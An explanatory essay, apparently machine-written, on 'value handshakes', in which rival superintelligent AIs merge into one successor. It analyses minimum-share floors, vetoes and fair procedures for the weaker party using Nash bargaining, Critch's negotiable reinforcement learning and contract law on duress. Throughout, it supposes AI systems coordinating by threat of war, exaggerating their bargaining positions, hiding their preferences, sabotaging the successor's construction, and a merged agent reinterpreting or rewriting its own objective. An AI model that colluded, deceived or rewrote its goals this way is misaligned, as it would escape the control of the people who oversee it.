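# Fairness floors, vetoes and fair procedures as safeguards when rival AIs merge their objectives

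## What a value handshake is and what a court would add

A value handshake is a proposed settlement in which rival superintelligent AIs, each far more capable than any human, avoid a war by replacing themselves with one successor. This successor, called the merged agent, pursues an agreed mix of their goals. Current AI systems have no means of merging in this way, and the idea belongs to bargaining theory and to speculation about how very capable agents would treat one another. It raises the old question of what a weaker party can get from a stronger one when no court has authority over either.

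The best-known account of a value handshake is in "The Hour I First Believed", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, posted on April 1, 2018. In the passage that LessWrong's *Values handshakes* reproduces, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, both calculate that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. So both rewrite themselves into a child superintelligence whose design they agreed on beforehand, and the child turns the universe into a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

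Alexander gives several reasons why both AIs would prefer this to fighting. Each side risks losing everything in a war. Weapons use up material that could have become paperclips. The winner may be too weak to resist a third party. A superintelligence about to lose might do something far worse than surrender, and Alexander's example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe. And if both sides can foresee who would win, they would learn nothing new by fighting.

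A treaty giving each AI half the universe would also avoid all of that, so merging must offer some further advantage. Alexander points out that some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a single agent can put each to its best use without negotiating a trade. A single agent also presents a united front to outsiders.

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the economic argument for this earlier, in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list. He began with two corporations that can either trade or merge. Trade carries the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts and of deals missed because one side knows something the other does not. A merger avoids some of these but brings agency costs, which are losses that arise because managers and employees have their own goals. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid the continuing agency costs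 as well by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. Each would only need to verify, during construction, that the new AI will pursue that average. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Both accounts assume that an AI has a utility function to average. Critics have replied that an AI's goals may lie somewhere inside a neural network in a form that is hard to state. Dai answered in a later discussion that AIs without explicit utility functions could still negotiate over values and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise, which he compared loosely to two people having and raising children together. He also expected self-improving AIs to end up with some explicit statement of their goals, since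 it would protect them from drift and manipulation. Without such a statement, the parties would find it harder to check that the successor has the right mixture of values, and figures like 60 and 40 would lose their exact meaning.

People also use "value handshake" for looser arrangements. In SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), a transcript, one speaker says the Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels have "something like a value handshake or merged values", in which each Mind remains separate but the others would unite to stop any that began doing something repulsive. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, has three rival AIs divide up space and build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. In both stories the parties still exist after the bargain and can complain about it,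 which they could not do after a value handshake in the strict sense because the merged agent would have replaced them.

### The bargain in numbers

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. A rational agent facing risk picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The merging weights set how much each party's utility counts in the merged agent's objective.

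Suppose AIs A and B contest one unit of resources. A would win a war with probability 0.9, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each AI's utility is linear, meaning that twice the share is worth twice as much to it, so we can use expected shares as payoffs. War would leave 0.8 of a unit, of which A expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and B expects 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. These two payoffs are the no-deal point, which is what each AI expects to get if bargaining fails. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point.

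Peace saves 0.20. Any division of the whole unit that gives A more than 0.72 and B more than 0.08 is better for both than war. Every such division is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no change can make one party better off without making the other worse off. Efficiency therefore rules out war but doesn't determine how to divide the 0.20.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | A's gain over war | B's gain over war |
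| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War (the no-deal point) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Handshake in proportion to strength | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Equal split of what peace saves | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The standard answer to the open question is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the no-deal point. Nash showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: it is efficient, it treats the parties alike when their positions are alike, its choice does not depend on the units of utility, and its choice does not change when unchosen options are removed. In the example, if A gains x then B gains 0.20 − x, and x(0.20 − x) is largest at x = 0.10. The product there is 0.0100, compared with 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0036 for the handshake in proportion to strength.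 *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a paper on bargaining between software agents, reaches the same result in another setting. Two agents with conflicting goals toss a coin that may be weighted to decide whose goal to carry out, and the product of their utilities is greatest when the coin is fair.

Even the Nash solution leaves A with more than four times B's share, because A's strength gives it 0.72 at the no-deal point. Under the proportional handshake, A benefits from its strength a second time, because it also gets nine tenths of what peace saves.

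All this assumes that the parties agree on the odds. If B wrongly believes it would win with probability 0.4, it will demand at least 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, while A still wants 0.72. These demands add up to 1.04, but there is only one unit to divide, so no division will persuade both of them to keep the peace.

The no-deal point also differs from a party's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. The two are equal here as long as either side can start the war and neither can change how it goes. If B could burn half the resources instead of a fifth, A could guarantee itself only 0.45. B would have no reason to burn that much, since it would be left with 0.05, but threatening to do so might move the no-deal point and win B better terms.

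One more trap lies in the weights themselves. The closest formal treatment of the handshake comes from Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, where two parties, perhaps companies or states, build a machine to act for both. Critch proves that a policy for the machine is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities:

w₁ × (party 1's expected utility) + w₂ × (party 2's expected utility), with neither weight negative and the two adding up to 1.

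If a 90-10 handshake means weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in this sum, B gets nothing in the standing example. Moving any amount of the resource from B to A raises the total, so the merged agent would give A the whole unit (a score of 0.90, where a 90-10 division scores 0.82). A weighted sum always gives everything to the side with the larger weight when both sides want the same resource and value it linearly. To get 0.90 and 0.10, the parties have to write the shares into the merged agent's objective, draw lots at nine to one over whose goal it will pursue, or have it maximise a weighted product instead of a sum. (The product of A's share to the power 0.9 and B's share to the power 0.1 is largest at exactly 0.90 and 0.10.) B needs to know which of these methods the handshake uses before signing it.

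Critch's main result shows that fixed weights are generally not Pareto optimal when the parties have different beliefs about the world. An optimal machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and over time it shifts priority towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. Two parties who are each confident of being right would both welcome this arrangement at the outset because each expects to gain priority, but one of them will lose it.

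### The worry about force, and four safeguards

A's 0.90 is its forecast chance of winning a war. The calculation leaves out the merit of A's goals and how A became strong, and the settlement turns the power to conquer into a permanent share of the future. It also gives A a reason to arm before the talks begin. If A can raise its chance of victory from 0.90 to 0.95, a proportional handshake gives it another 0.05 of everything.

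An AI can also get a better deal by being more willing to see things destroyed. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two AIs with hostile goals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, would probably lose an all-out conflict with the United States and its AI, Elara-3. They still get three quarters of space, because Elara-3 is averse to risk and to the deaths a war would cause. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about real AIs, but in ordinary bargaining, too, the side that minds war less can ask for more.

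A defender of the handshake can correctly reply that B is still better off with 0.10 than with 0.08. But any safeguard for B must also leave A better off than war would. As Critch stresses, parties who do not find a joint system attractive enough will compete separately instead, and then the question of whose values it should serve no longer arises.

Four safeguards are candidates. A floor is a minimum share or payoff that the merged agent must leave each party, whatever the merging weights. A veto right lets a party block a class of the merged agent's actions, which triggers a default that the terms state in advance. The parties might also settle terms behind a veil of uncertainty, before they know who will be stronger, so that each has a selfish reason to care how the weaker side fares. Alexander suggests something similar, that superintelligences might adjust their weights to do better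 in the cases where they are less powerful. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on his essay, quotes this suggestion and objects that it is unclear which situation counts as the one behind the veil. The fourth safeguard is to exclude extortion, which means gaining by threatening a harm that one would have no reason to inflict except to win concessions for holding back, though the exact definition is disputed.

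The terms of a merger could include any of these safeguards. A safeguard is useful there only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every party does best by accepting it and keeping to it without an outside body forcing them to.

### What a contract court does

When companies agree to such terms, they can usually rely on an adjudicator, a body outside the bargain that can judge the terms and refuse them, change them or compel the parties to carry them out. In 2008, Dai supposed that minds unable to merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement. He then asked who could be that third party once only two blocs remained.

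*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 forum post, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's hope that future robots will keep the peace among themselves through the same law that protects humans. The post replies that AIs able to combine their utility functions would not need laws for that purpose. This may be right once the merged agent exists, but it doesn't address how the two parties settle the terms of the merger while they are still separate.

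American contract law shows what is missing. Section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the common law, deals with threats. Under the test in Varsity Tutors' exam guide, a contract is voidable for duress if an improper threat induced the victim to agree and left the victim no reasonable alternative. Threats of a crime or a tort (a civil wrong) are improper. Threats of lawful acts can also be improper, such as a threat to sue as leverage for an unrelated concession. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), a supplier threatens to hold up a shipment unless the buyer pays more than the contract price. There is no duress if the buyer could get identical goods elsewhere. "Voidable" means that the victim can either ask a court to cancel the contract or keep it, as Open Casebook's *Defenses* explains.

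Section 208 covers unconscionable bargains, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Unconscionable Contracts* (2016) describes as very one-sided, unfair, oppressive or the product of unequal bargaining power. A court may refuse to enforce such a contract, enforce it without the offending term, or limit the term to avoid the unconscionable result. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states adopt for sales of goods, has a nearly identical rule. The Massachusetts version, in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-302*, also requires that the parties have a reasonable opportunity to present evidence about the contract's commercial setting, purpose and effect.

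PastPaperHero's *Austin Instrument, Inc. v. Loral Corp., 29 N.Y.2d 124 (1971)* summarises a New York case that shows the whole sequence. Loral had Navy contracts and depended on Austin for parts. Austin threatened to stop deliveries it already owed unless Loral paid higher prices, some of them retroactive, and gave it all of a second subcontract. The court found that no substitute supplier could deliver in time and that delay would have exposed Loral to damages or cancellation. It held the price increases voidable and let Loral recover what it had paid above the original prices. A supplier who expects that outcome has little to gain from the threat, so a court can protect weaker parties who never go to court.

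The legal tests for unconscionability and duress are vague. Spanogle (1969), in *Analyzing Unconscionability Problems*, complained that unconscionability is so vague that neither courts nor the people who draft contracts can be certain when it applies. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge notes that critics have called the terms used to define duress, "improper" and "bad faith", incoherent and meaningless. In the *University of Chicago Law Review*, he proposes a "contrived-threat" test, under which a threat is coercive if the threatener would not have done what it threatened had it been unable to make the threat. This is close to the definition of extortion given above. Vague standards are workable in human law because a judge applies them case by case, but two AIs with no judge need a rule precise enough that both can tell, before they merge, whether the terms satisfy it.

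In the standing example, A threatens war, which is about as improper as a threat can be, and B's only alternative is worth 0.08. A court would therefore treat the 90-10 handshake as voidable, and arguably the equal split too. But if the court could only cancel the deal, B's payoff would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. Cancellation helped Loral because Austin could not lawfully respond with force and the original contract still bound it at the old price. A court backed by a state rules out violence and so changes the no-deal point itself. This may be worth more to the weaker party than any power to strike out a clause, and it is the hardest part to reproduce between two superintelligences.

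### Three moments of failure

Without a court, a safeguard such as a floor that guarantees B 0.15 of the unit can fail when the parties accept the terms, when they build the merged agent, or afterwards.

The floor may never enter the deal at acceptance. A would do better with the remaining 0.85 than with war, which is worth only 0.72 to it. But A may still threaten to fight unless B drops the demand, and B must decide whether to believe the threat. Under Section 208, a court examines a contract as it stood "at the time the contract is made", so a judge would ask whether the pressure at this point was fair. Without a court, B has only its own estimate of A's resolve.

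The parties may agree on 0.15 and still fail to build an agent that respects it, through error or through sabotage by the side with the better engineers. Dai's argument for merging depends on the claim that it is fairly easy to check a new AI while building it. The AI Futures Project is less sure. The AIs in its scenario are only "fairly certain" that they have built their deal into Consensus-1's goals, because alignment is difficult. The handover is also dangerous, because whichever party gives up its resources last could decide to keep them. Programs that each side can read may remove some of this risk.

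Afterwards, a promise lasts only as long as something holds its maker to it. Suppose that A and B skip the merger and draw lots for the whole unit, at nine to one in A's favour. If A loses the draw, it can go to war. B then gets something only if it wins both the draw and the war, a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Since war destroys a fifth of the prize, B's expected payoff is 0.008, a tenth of what it would get by fighting at the start.

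A completed merger removes that danger because A no longer exists, but B no longer exists either. The remedy for duress depends on a victim who can later ask a court to cancel the contract, and after a value handshake there is no such victim. If the merged agent later interprets the floor differently or rewrites its own objective, only the merged agent can object.

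## Guaranteed minimum shares in bargaining theory

A floor is the easiest of the four safeguards to state, but it is harder to explain why A would accept one. Nash's solution comes from cooperative game theory, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains, offers tools for cases where agents can rely on an outside authority to enforce binding agreements. Two AIs without such an authority need a floor that the stronger side prefers to war.

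### What a floor adds to the weights

In the running example, a weight of 0.1 in a weighted sum of utilities gets B nothing, and raising it to 0.49 would not help. At 0.51 B gets everything, and at exactly 0.5 every division scores the same. Unless the weights are equal, then, bargaining over them only decides which party gets everything.

Critch lists a more general version of this among the problems his theorem leaves open. A pair of weights may pick out a whole range of efficient outcomes, and some of them may be worse for one party than its no-deal point. He points out that maximising one side's utility with no regard for the other is Pareto optimal, though no two nations would agree to it. One remedy he suggests is to adjust the utility functions slightly so that the line of efficient outcomes curves and each pair of weights picks out a single point.

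Even when utilities are curved, maximizing their weighted sum doesn't generally give each side a share equal to its weight. If each side's utility were the square root of its share, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give B about 1.2% of the resource. Maximizing the weighted product does give a 90-10 split. At that split, moving a thousandth of the resource from A to B shrinks A's share by a ninth of a percent and raises B's by one percent. A's share counts nine times as heavily in the product, so the two effects cancel and no small move improves the score.

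A floor works on the weighted sum directly. Let a and b be the two shares and f the floor. The merged agent then has this problem:

maximise 0.9a + 0.1b, where a + b = 1 and b is at least f.

The merged agent still gains by giving more to A, so it stops only when B is down to the floor, f. A then gets 1 − f, and the score is 0.9(1 − f) + 0.1f = 0.9 − 0.8f. Each unit of floor lowers the score by 0.8. Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint. It is also how much the merged agent would gain, by its own standard, for each unit it managed to lower the floor by reinterpreting it.

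The weights no longer affect the division. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B would still get exactly f, and only the shadow price would change, to 0.2. Parties who combine a weighted sum with a floor should therefore focus on negotiating the floor. Under the weighted product, B gets 0.10 without a floor, so a floor below 0.10 changes nothing, and a higher one raises B's share exactly to the floor.

### How high a floor the stronger side will accept

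A expects 0.72 from war and keeps 1 − f under the handshake, where f is the floor. It signs only if 1 − f is at least 0.72, so the largest floor that is self-enforcing at signing is 0.28. A would accept a floor of 0.25, which leaves it with 0.75, but would rather fight than accept a floor of 0.30, which leaves it with 0.70.

B expects 0.08 from war, so a floor below that gives it no reason to sign. The gap between 0.08 and 0.28 is the fifth of the resource that war would destroy. In general, if A would win with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the resource, the highest floor A will accept is 1 − p(1 − d). The table gives this limit for several values of p and d.

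| A's chance of winning | War destroys 5% | War destroys 20% | War destroys 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.145 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows that even an A that is certain to win will accept a floor as large as the fraction that fighting would destroy. But if A can win quickly and with little destruction, B has almost no bargaining power, however good the case for its goals. Threats can raise or lower this limit because they may change what each side would get if they failed to agree.

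B may not get the highest floor that A would accept, because A would prefer any lower one. Splitting the savings from peace equally would give B only 0.18. B also has to guess what A's limit is, and Critch warns that each party has some incentive to exaggerate its no-deal point. If A can persuade B that war is worth 0.76 to A, the apparent limit falls from 0.28 to 0.24.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch suggests treating each side's no-deal payoff as a random variable. He uses this idea to explain why efficiency matters. A wasteful plan may needlessly fall below one side's no-deal payoff, and that side will walk away. Demanding a high floor carries a similar risk. Suppose B knows only that A values war at somewhere between 0.67 and 0.77, all equally likely, and that B's own war payoff is 0.08. A floor of 0.23 for B is safe, because it leaves A with 0.77. A floor of 0.28 has an even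 chance of starting a war, so B's expected payoff from demanding it is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.18, which is less than the 0.23 B could get safely.

### What to measure a floor in

The standing example uses shares of a resource because both AIs value it linearly. In general, a clause that guarantees B "at least 0.25 units of utility" has no fixed meaning. A utility function describes an agent's choices, including its choices between gambles, and multiplying all of B's utilities by ten or adding a hundred to each changes none of those choices. Nor can the AIs' choices reveal whether a unit of B's utility is larger than a unit of A's. Nash's solution avoids this problem because its outcome doesn't depend on the units, but whoever writes a floor has to choose how to measure it.

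The most obvious way to set the floor is as a share of resources, such as a quarter of all matter or energy. This protects B's means of pursuing its goals, and both sides can measure it without knowing what those goals are. But the merged agent could meet the floor with the quarter that is hardest to reach or least suited to making thumbtacks. And no amount of matter would compensate B if it cares mainly about what happens in A's part of the universe.

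The parties could instead guarantee B a fraction of its best outcome. They set B's utility at 0 when it gets nothing and at 1 when it gets everything, and promise it a utility of at least 0.25. This protects how well B's goals are achieved and lets the merged agent achieve them in whatever way uses the least of the resource. If B's utility is the square root of its share, a sixteenth of the resource is enough. But B then has a reason to hide how easily it is satisfied, because it could get a quarter of the resource by claiming that its utility is linear.

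A can also cheat by moving the zero point of the same scale. Suppose the contract sets zero at the worst outcome B can conceive of, and that this outcome is nine times as far below B getting nothing as B's best outcome is above it. Getting nothing then scores 0.9, so the merged agent can meet a floor of 0.25 without giving B anything.

A more egalitarian floor is based on the random dictator, a lottery whose winner decides everything. With n parties, each has a 1/n chance of getting its best outcome, and the floor guarantees each at least its expected utility from the lottery. The calculation uses only each party's own utilities, so it doesn't require comparing utilities between parties. It also ignores strength, so it appeals to B, but A would refuse it. If two parties want the same resource, the floor is 0.5, well above the limit of 0.28. If war would destroy a fifth of the resource, the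 stronger side will accept 0.5 only if its chance of winning is at most 0.625. The paperclip AI in Scott Alexander's story has a 60% chance of winning, so it would narrowly accept if war were that destructive.

Counting the parties invites fraud as well. If A splits itself into nine copies before the talks, there are ten parties, and B's floor drops from 0.5 to 0.1. A rule that counts distinct goals would stop exact copies, but A could give each copy a slightly different goal. (Programs that renegotiate can guarantee a minimum on yet another basis, which depends on what their original strategies would have given them.)

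Theory does not pick out one measure of fairness as the easiest to uphold. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) models parties who may be able to impose outcomes that break a social norm, at a cost to themselves, and examines which outcomes a society can most easily sustain. Depending on the assumptions about the technology, the easiest to sustain may be the Nash solution, an equal split of money, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. This suggests examining how A and B could each break a floor before choosing the units to set it in.

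However the floor is measured, the terms must also specify whether it applies on average or in every outcome. If B has a one-in-four chance of getting the whole unit and otherwise gets nothing, a floor of 0.25 is met on average but not in every outcome.

### Moehler's guarantee of basic needs

Groups in laboratory experiments have often chosen a guaranteed minimum, possibly because people care about fairness. The philosopher Michael Moehler argues that even purely self-interested parties would choose one for the sake of peace. In *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, Moehler (2010) argues that the ordinary Nash solution cannot keep cooperation stable when people deal with each other repeatedly. His amended version first brings each person up to a minimum standard of living and then applies the Nash solution.

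He developed the idea in his book *Minimal Morality* (2018), which presents a moral theory with two levels. *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019), a response to the book, describes one level as traditional morality, with its shared values and practices. The guarantee belongs to the other level, which is for people whose moral disagreements are too deep for them to rely on traditional morality. They have no convention for settling their dispute, cannot appeal to an impartial arbitrator, and are prepared to use violence. Two AIs negotiating a value handshake are in much the same position.

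*Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) gives the fullest criticism and also sets out Moehler's reasoning step by step. Moehler assumes that the parties are prudent and prefer peace on nearly any terms to violent conflict. The Nash solution may leave the weaker party without enough to live on, and people in that position will take what they need by force. The stronger party cannot ignore this threat, because even the weakest people can kill the strongest. Moehler therefore argues that it is in everyone's interest to start from a position in which each party's basic needs are secure.

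Messina and Wiens reply that the guarantee is either unnecessary or unacceptable to the stronger side. They use the same model of war as the standing example. They read Moehler as first giving the weaker party a credit that raises it from its no-deal point to its minimum. The parties then divide the rest by the Nash solution, treating the minimum as the weaker party's new no-deal point.

Suppose B needs 0.15. It gets a credit of 0.07, and the procedure ends with 0.25 for B and 0.75 for A, which A would accept rather than fight. But the ordinary Nash solution already gives B 0.18, more than it needs, so B did not need to be pacified. If B instead needs 0.20, the Nash solution gives it too little. The credit is then 0.12, B ends with 0.30, and A is left with 0.70, less than the 0.72 it could get by fighting. Messina and Wiens prove that whenever the Nash solution leaves the weaker party short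 of its minimum, the stronger one prefers war to the amended solution.

The proof is sound, but it depends on helping B twice, once with the credit and again with the higher no-deal point. If the parties only raise B's no-deal point to 0.20 and then split the remaining gain equally, B gets 0.24 and A gets 0.76, which A prefers to war. A simple floor that tops B up to 0.20 leaves A with 0.80. Both versions work for any minimum up to 0.28, so the objection rules out one way of building a guarantee but not the simple floor.

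A still needs a reason to offer 0.20 when the Nash solution would give B only 0.18. With linear utility, B can't credibly threaten war, since it prefers 0.18 in peace to an expected 0.08 from war. But suppose B's goal is to keep one ecosystem alive, and any share below 0.20 is useless for that. B then loses nothing by refusing 0.18 and fighting for its one chance in ten. A prefers 0.80 from peace to 0.72 from war, so it gives B the 0.20. B's own preferences justify the floor here, without a separate principle of stability. This depends on B having a true threshold, which an AI that simply wants as many thumbtacks as possible does not have. Messina and Wiens allow that a guarantee may be rational for this sort of reason, when leaving one side short would lower both sides' long-run payoffs.

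Moehler's argument also assumes that the parties will have to go on living together. By Messina and Wiens' account, this is why he adds the guarantee to the ordinary Nash solution, which he regards as the natural agreement in a one-off conflict. But once AIs A and B merge, B no longer exists separately and can't revolt if it gets too little, so A can discount the danger that persuades Moehler's prudent people to accept the guarantee.

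Moehler concedes that the notion of a minimum is vague, and he assumes that the members of a society will agree on how to define and measure it. The guarantee also lapses if both parties are below subsistence and there is too little to bring both up to it. In that case, he falls back on the ordinary Nash solution.

Another of Messina and Wiens' objections undercuts Moehler's claim that his principle is the only rational way to settle such conflicts, but it somewhat supports floors. In his game, as they reconstruct it, each party picks a rule for dividing the prize, and they fight if the rules differ. The only rules available are his principle, "everything to me" and "everything to you". If the parties can also choose fixed divisions, such as three eighths to one and five eighths to the other, every division that both prefer to war becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by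 departing from it alone.

In the standing example, that covers every share for B between 0.08 and 0.28. If A is sure that B will insist on 0.25, A's best response is to accept, even though A would prefer to give 0.18 or less. Greater strength does not by itself make the concession irrational. Strength, a precedent or a conspicuous round number may influence which equilibrium the parties expect. This supports a floor less strongly than Moehler hoped, since equally rational parties could settle at 0.09.

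### Floors against losing a bet

Up to now A and B have agreed about how the world works. When they disagree, efficiency can put one of them at risk even if they are equally strong. In Critch's theorem, the efficient machine gives more priority over time to the party that predicts better. At each moment, a party's weight is its starting weight times the probability that party assigned to everything the machine has seen so far.

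In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer to bet on the colour, even though neither cares what colour the cake is.

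No fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities can reproduce it. The robot always gives Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below one third, always gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between. The peer-reviewed version, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* by Desai, Critch and Russell, stresses that each party judges efficiency by its own beliefs, before the machine acts. The researchers also built and ran a simple agent of this kind, which settled bets as the theorem predicts.

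The same thing happens to A and B if they start with equal weights and disagree about the probability of some event, which A puts at 0.9 and B at 0.1. If the event occurs, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Because both value the resource linearly, the merged agent gives the whole unit to A, which now has nine times B's weight. If the event does not occur, B gets the whole unit. Each party expects 0.90 units, but one of them will get nothing.

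If a floor of 0.2 must hold in every outcome, the winner gets 0.8 and the loser 0.2, so each party expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. That is 0.16, or nearly a fifth, less than each expected without the floor. A floor that applied only on average, by each party's own beliefs, would have no effect here, because both already expect 0.90.

The loss exists only by the parties' own estimates, which add up to 1.80 without a floor even though there is only one unit to divide. An observer who thinks the event has an even chance of happening would expect each party to get 0.50 on average with or without the floor, which only makes the result less extreme. But if A and B trust their own beliefs and value the resource linearly, each will want to remove the floor. Neither party would then argue for keeping it, whereas B would argue for a floor that protected it against A's superior strength.

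The floor lowers expected value less when returns diminish. Suppose Critch's robot could cut the cake anywhere, and the value of a slice rose in a straight line from 0 to 20 over the first half of the cake and from 20 to 30 over the second. A fifth of the cake would then be worth 8 and four fifths 26. With a floor of a fifth, Alice and Bob would each expect 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 8 = 24.2 instead of 27, a loss of about a tenth. The observer with even odds would expect each of them to get 17 with the floor and 15 without it, and so would see the floor as an improvement.

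Repeated disagreements are harder on the loser. If each party's utility were the logarithm of its share, the merged agent would always give each party a share equal to its current weight, and no party's share would ever fall to zero. But if A and B disagreed in the same way about three independent events and A was right each time, A's weight would be 729 times B's, and B would get less than 0.14% of the resource.

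Both sides may also be wrong to trust the bet. The theorem assumes that each knows what the other believes and has decided not to change its mind. Critch told Filan that people rarely reach that point. He finds that when a disagreement seems to persist, longer discussion always turns up a confusion, a miscommunication or a difference in information. He added that people and computers can change their beliefs by thinking, without new observations, which the theorem does not allow for. A party that suspects the disagreement is a misunderstanding has good reason to insure against losing its whole future on the bet.

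Critch does not recommend the arrangement. He told Filan that the result is partly negative, that its dynamics lead to many bad outcomes, and that a negotiation aimed only at cooperation may exploit people's differences in belief at the expense of other principles such as fairness. He values efficiency mainly because it helps the parties reach agreement, so by his reasoning a floor is a mistake if it makes either of them walk away. If A and B are equally strong and war destroys a fifth of the resource, the floor gives neither a reason to walk away, because each expects 0.74 with the floor and only 0.40 from fighting.

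The argument for a floor is strongest when the parties still exist after the bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the theorem to contracts and treaties, and notes that such bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. A loser left with nothing has no reason to uphold it. If the parties are equally strong, the loser can expect 0.40 from fighting, so a floor of 0.2 is too low to stop it. A floor of 0.40 would remove the incentive to fight, and each party would still expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 at the outset, more than the 0.50 from an even split. A treaty between two such AIs should therefore include a floor of at least 0.40. In a completed merger the loser can no longer fight, so the parties would want a floor only if they were cautious about their own beliefs.

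## Veto rights over what the merged agent does

Unlike a floor, which fixes what B gets, a veto only lets B refuse. What B gains by refusing depends on the default set in the terms, so whoever writes the default largely decides B's share.

### The default sets the price

Suppose the merged agent needs B's consent to use the contested unit, everything lies idle until B gives it, and someone can still bargain for each side after the merger. The no-deal point inside the merger is then zero for both sides, so A's strength in war no longer affects the bargain, and the Nash solution gives each side 0.50. A can foresee this before signing and expects 0.72 from war, so it won't sign.

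A might accept a narrower veto. Let B's consent be necessary for only a fraction v of the resources, while the merged agent divides the rest 90-10. The two sides split the vetoed part equally, so B gets

0.5v + 0.1(1 − v) = 0.10 + 0.4v

and A gets 0.90 − 0.4v. A signs only if this is at least 0.72, so v can be at most 0.45. B then gets 0.28, the same as under the highest floor A would accept.

The limits depend on the default. In every row of the table, each side gets what the default would give it plus half of what the default would waste.

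| If B refuses, the vetoed part | B's share of that part after bargaining | Largest fraction A lets the veto cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lies idle | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| goes 0.72 to A and 0.08 to B, as in a war, and the rest is lost | 0.18 | all of it |
| goes 90-10 | 0.10 | all of it, but the veto is worth nothing |
| goes to B | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe the same dependence in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Two people hold different amounts of apples and coconuts and would both gain by trading. Neither will accept a trade that leaves him worse off than he started, so their starting holdings fix the range of possible bargains. Each conceals how much he wants a deal, and a perfect bargainer could take the whole gain from the trade.

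The equal split therefore assumes that both sides bargain equally well. Suppose B has a veto over 0.45 of the resources, which sit idle if the two sides can't agree. If the merged agent can make one final offer on A's behalf, B's representative should accept even a tiny share of the vetoed part, since refusing would leave B with none of it. B then ends up with little more than 0.055, its tenth of the rest, which is less than it could expect from war. If B's side can make the final offer, B gets up to 0.505, and A would have done better to fight. A floor of 0.18 would spare both sides this risk. A veto makes more sense when B can't say in advance what it needs protection from.

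### Unanimity and holdout

If every party has a veto over everything, the group decides by unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock defend this in another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*. Under any other rule, they argue, a minority must put up with decisions it can't prevent or claim compensation for. Their example is an oil pool with many owners. An owner with unusually modern equipment may want collective limits on drilling and still lose when a majority sets quotas that suit the others. If the quotas needed his consent, the others would have to offer terms he could accept.

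Unanimity doesn't block every change that hurts someone, because the winners can compensate the losers. Buchanan and Tullock consider a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. If the damage costs more than cleaning up, everyone can agree to tax the householders to pay for the factory's new equipment. Similarly, a merged agent facing B's veto could carry out any project that sets back B's goals, as long as A gains enough from it to compensate B.

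Buchanan and Tullock would give up unanimity only because agreement is hard to reach. They describe towns where the owners of any 20% of the property near a site can block a change in its permitted use. If everyone had to consent, the most stubborn owner could hold out for the whole gain. Under the 20% rule, he is more likely to accept compensation, because he may not find enough neighbours to join his protest. Two AIs can't use this remedy, because any rule short of unanimity lets one of them decide alone. B also lacks the usual reason to accept majority rule, which is that each voter expects to win often enough. With a tenth of the votes, B would lose every disagreement.

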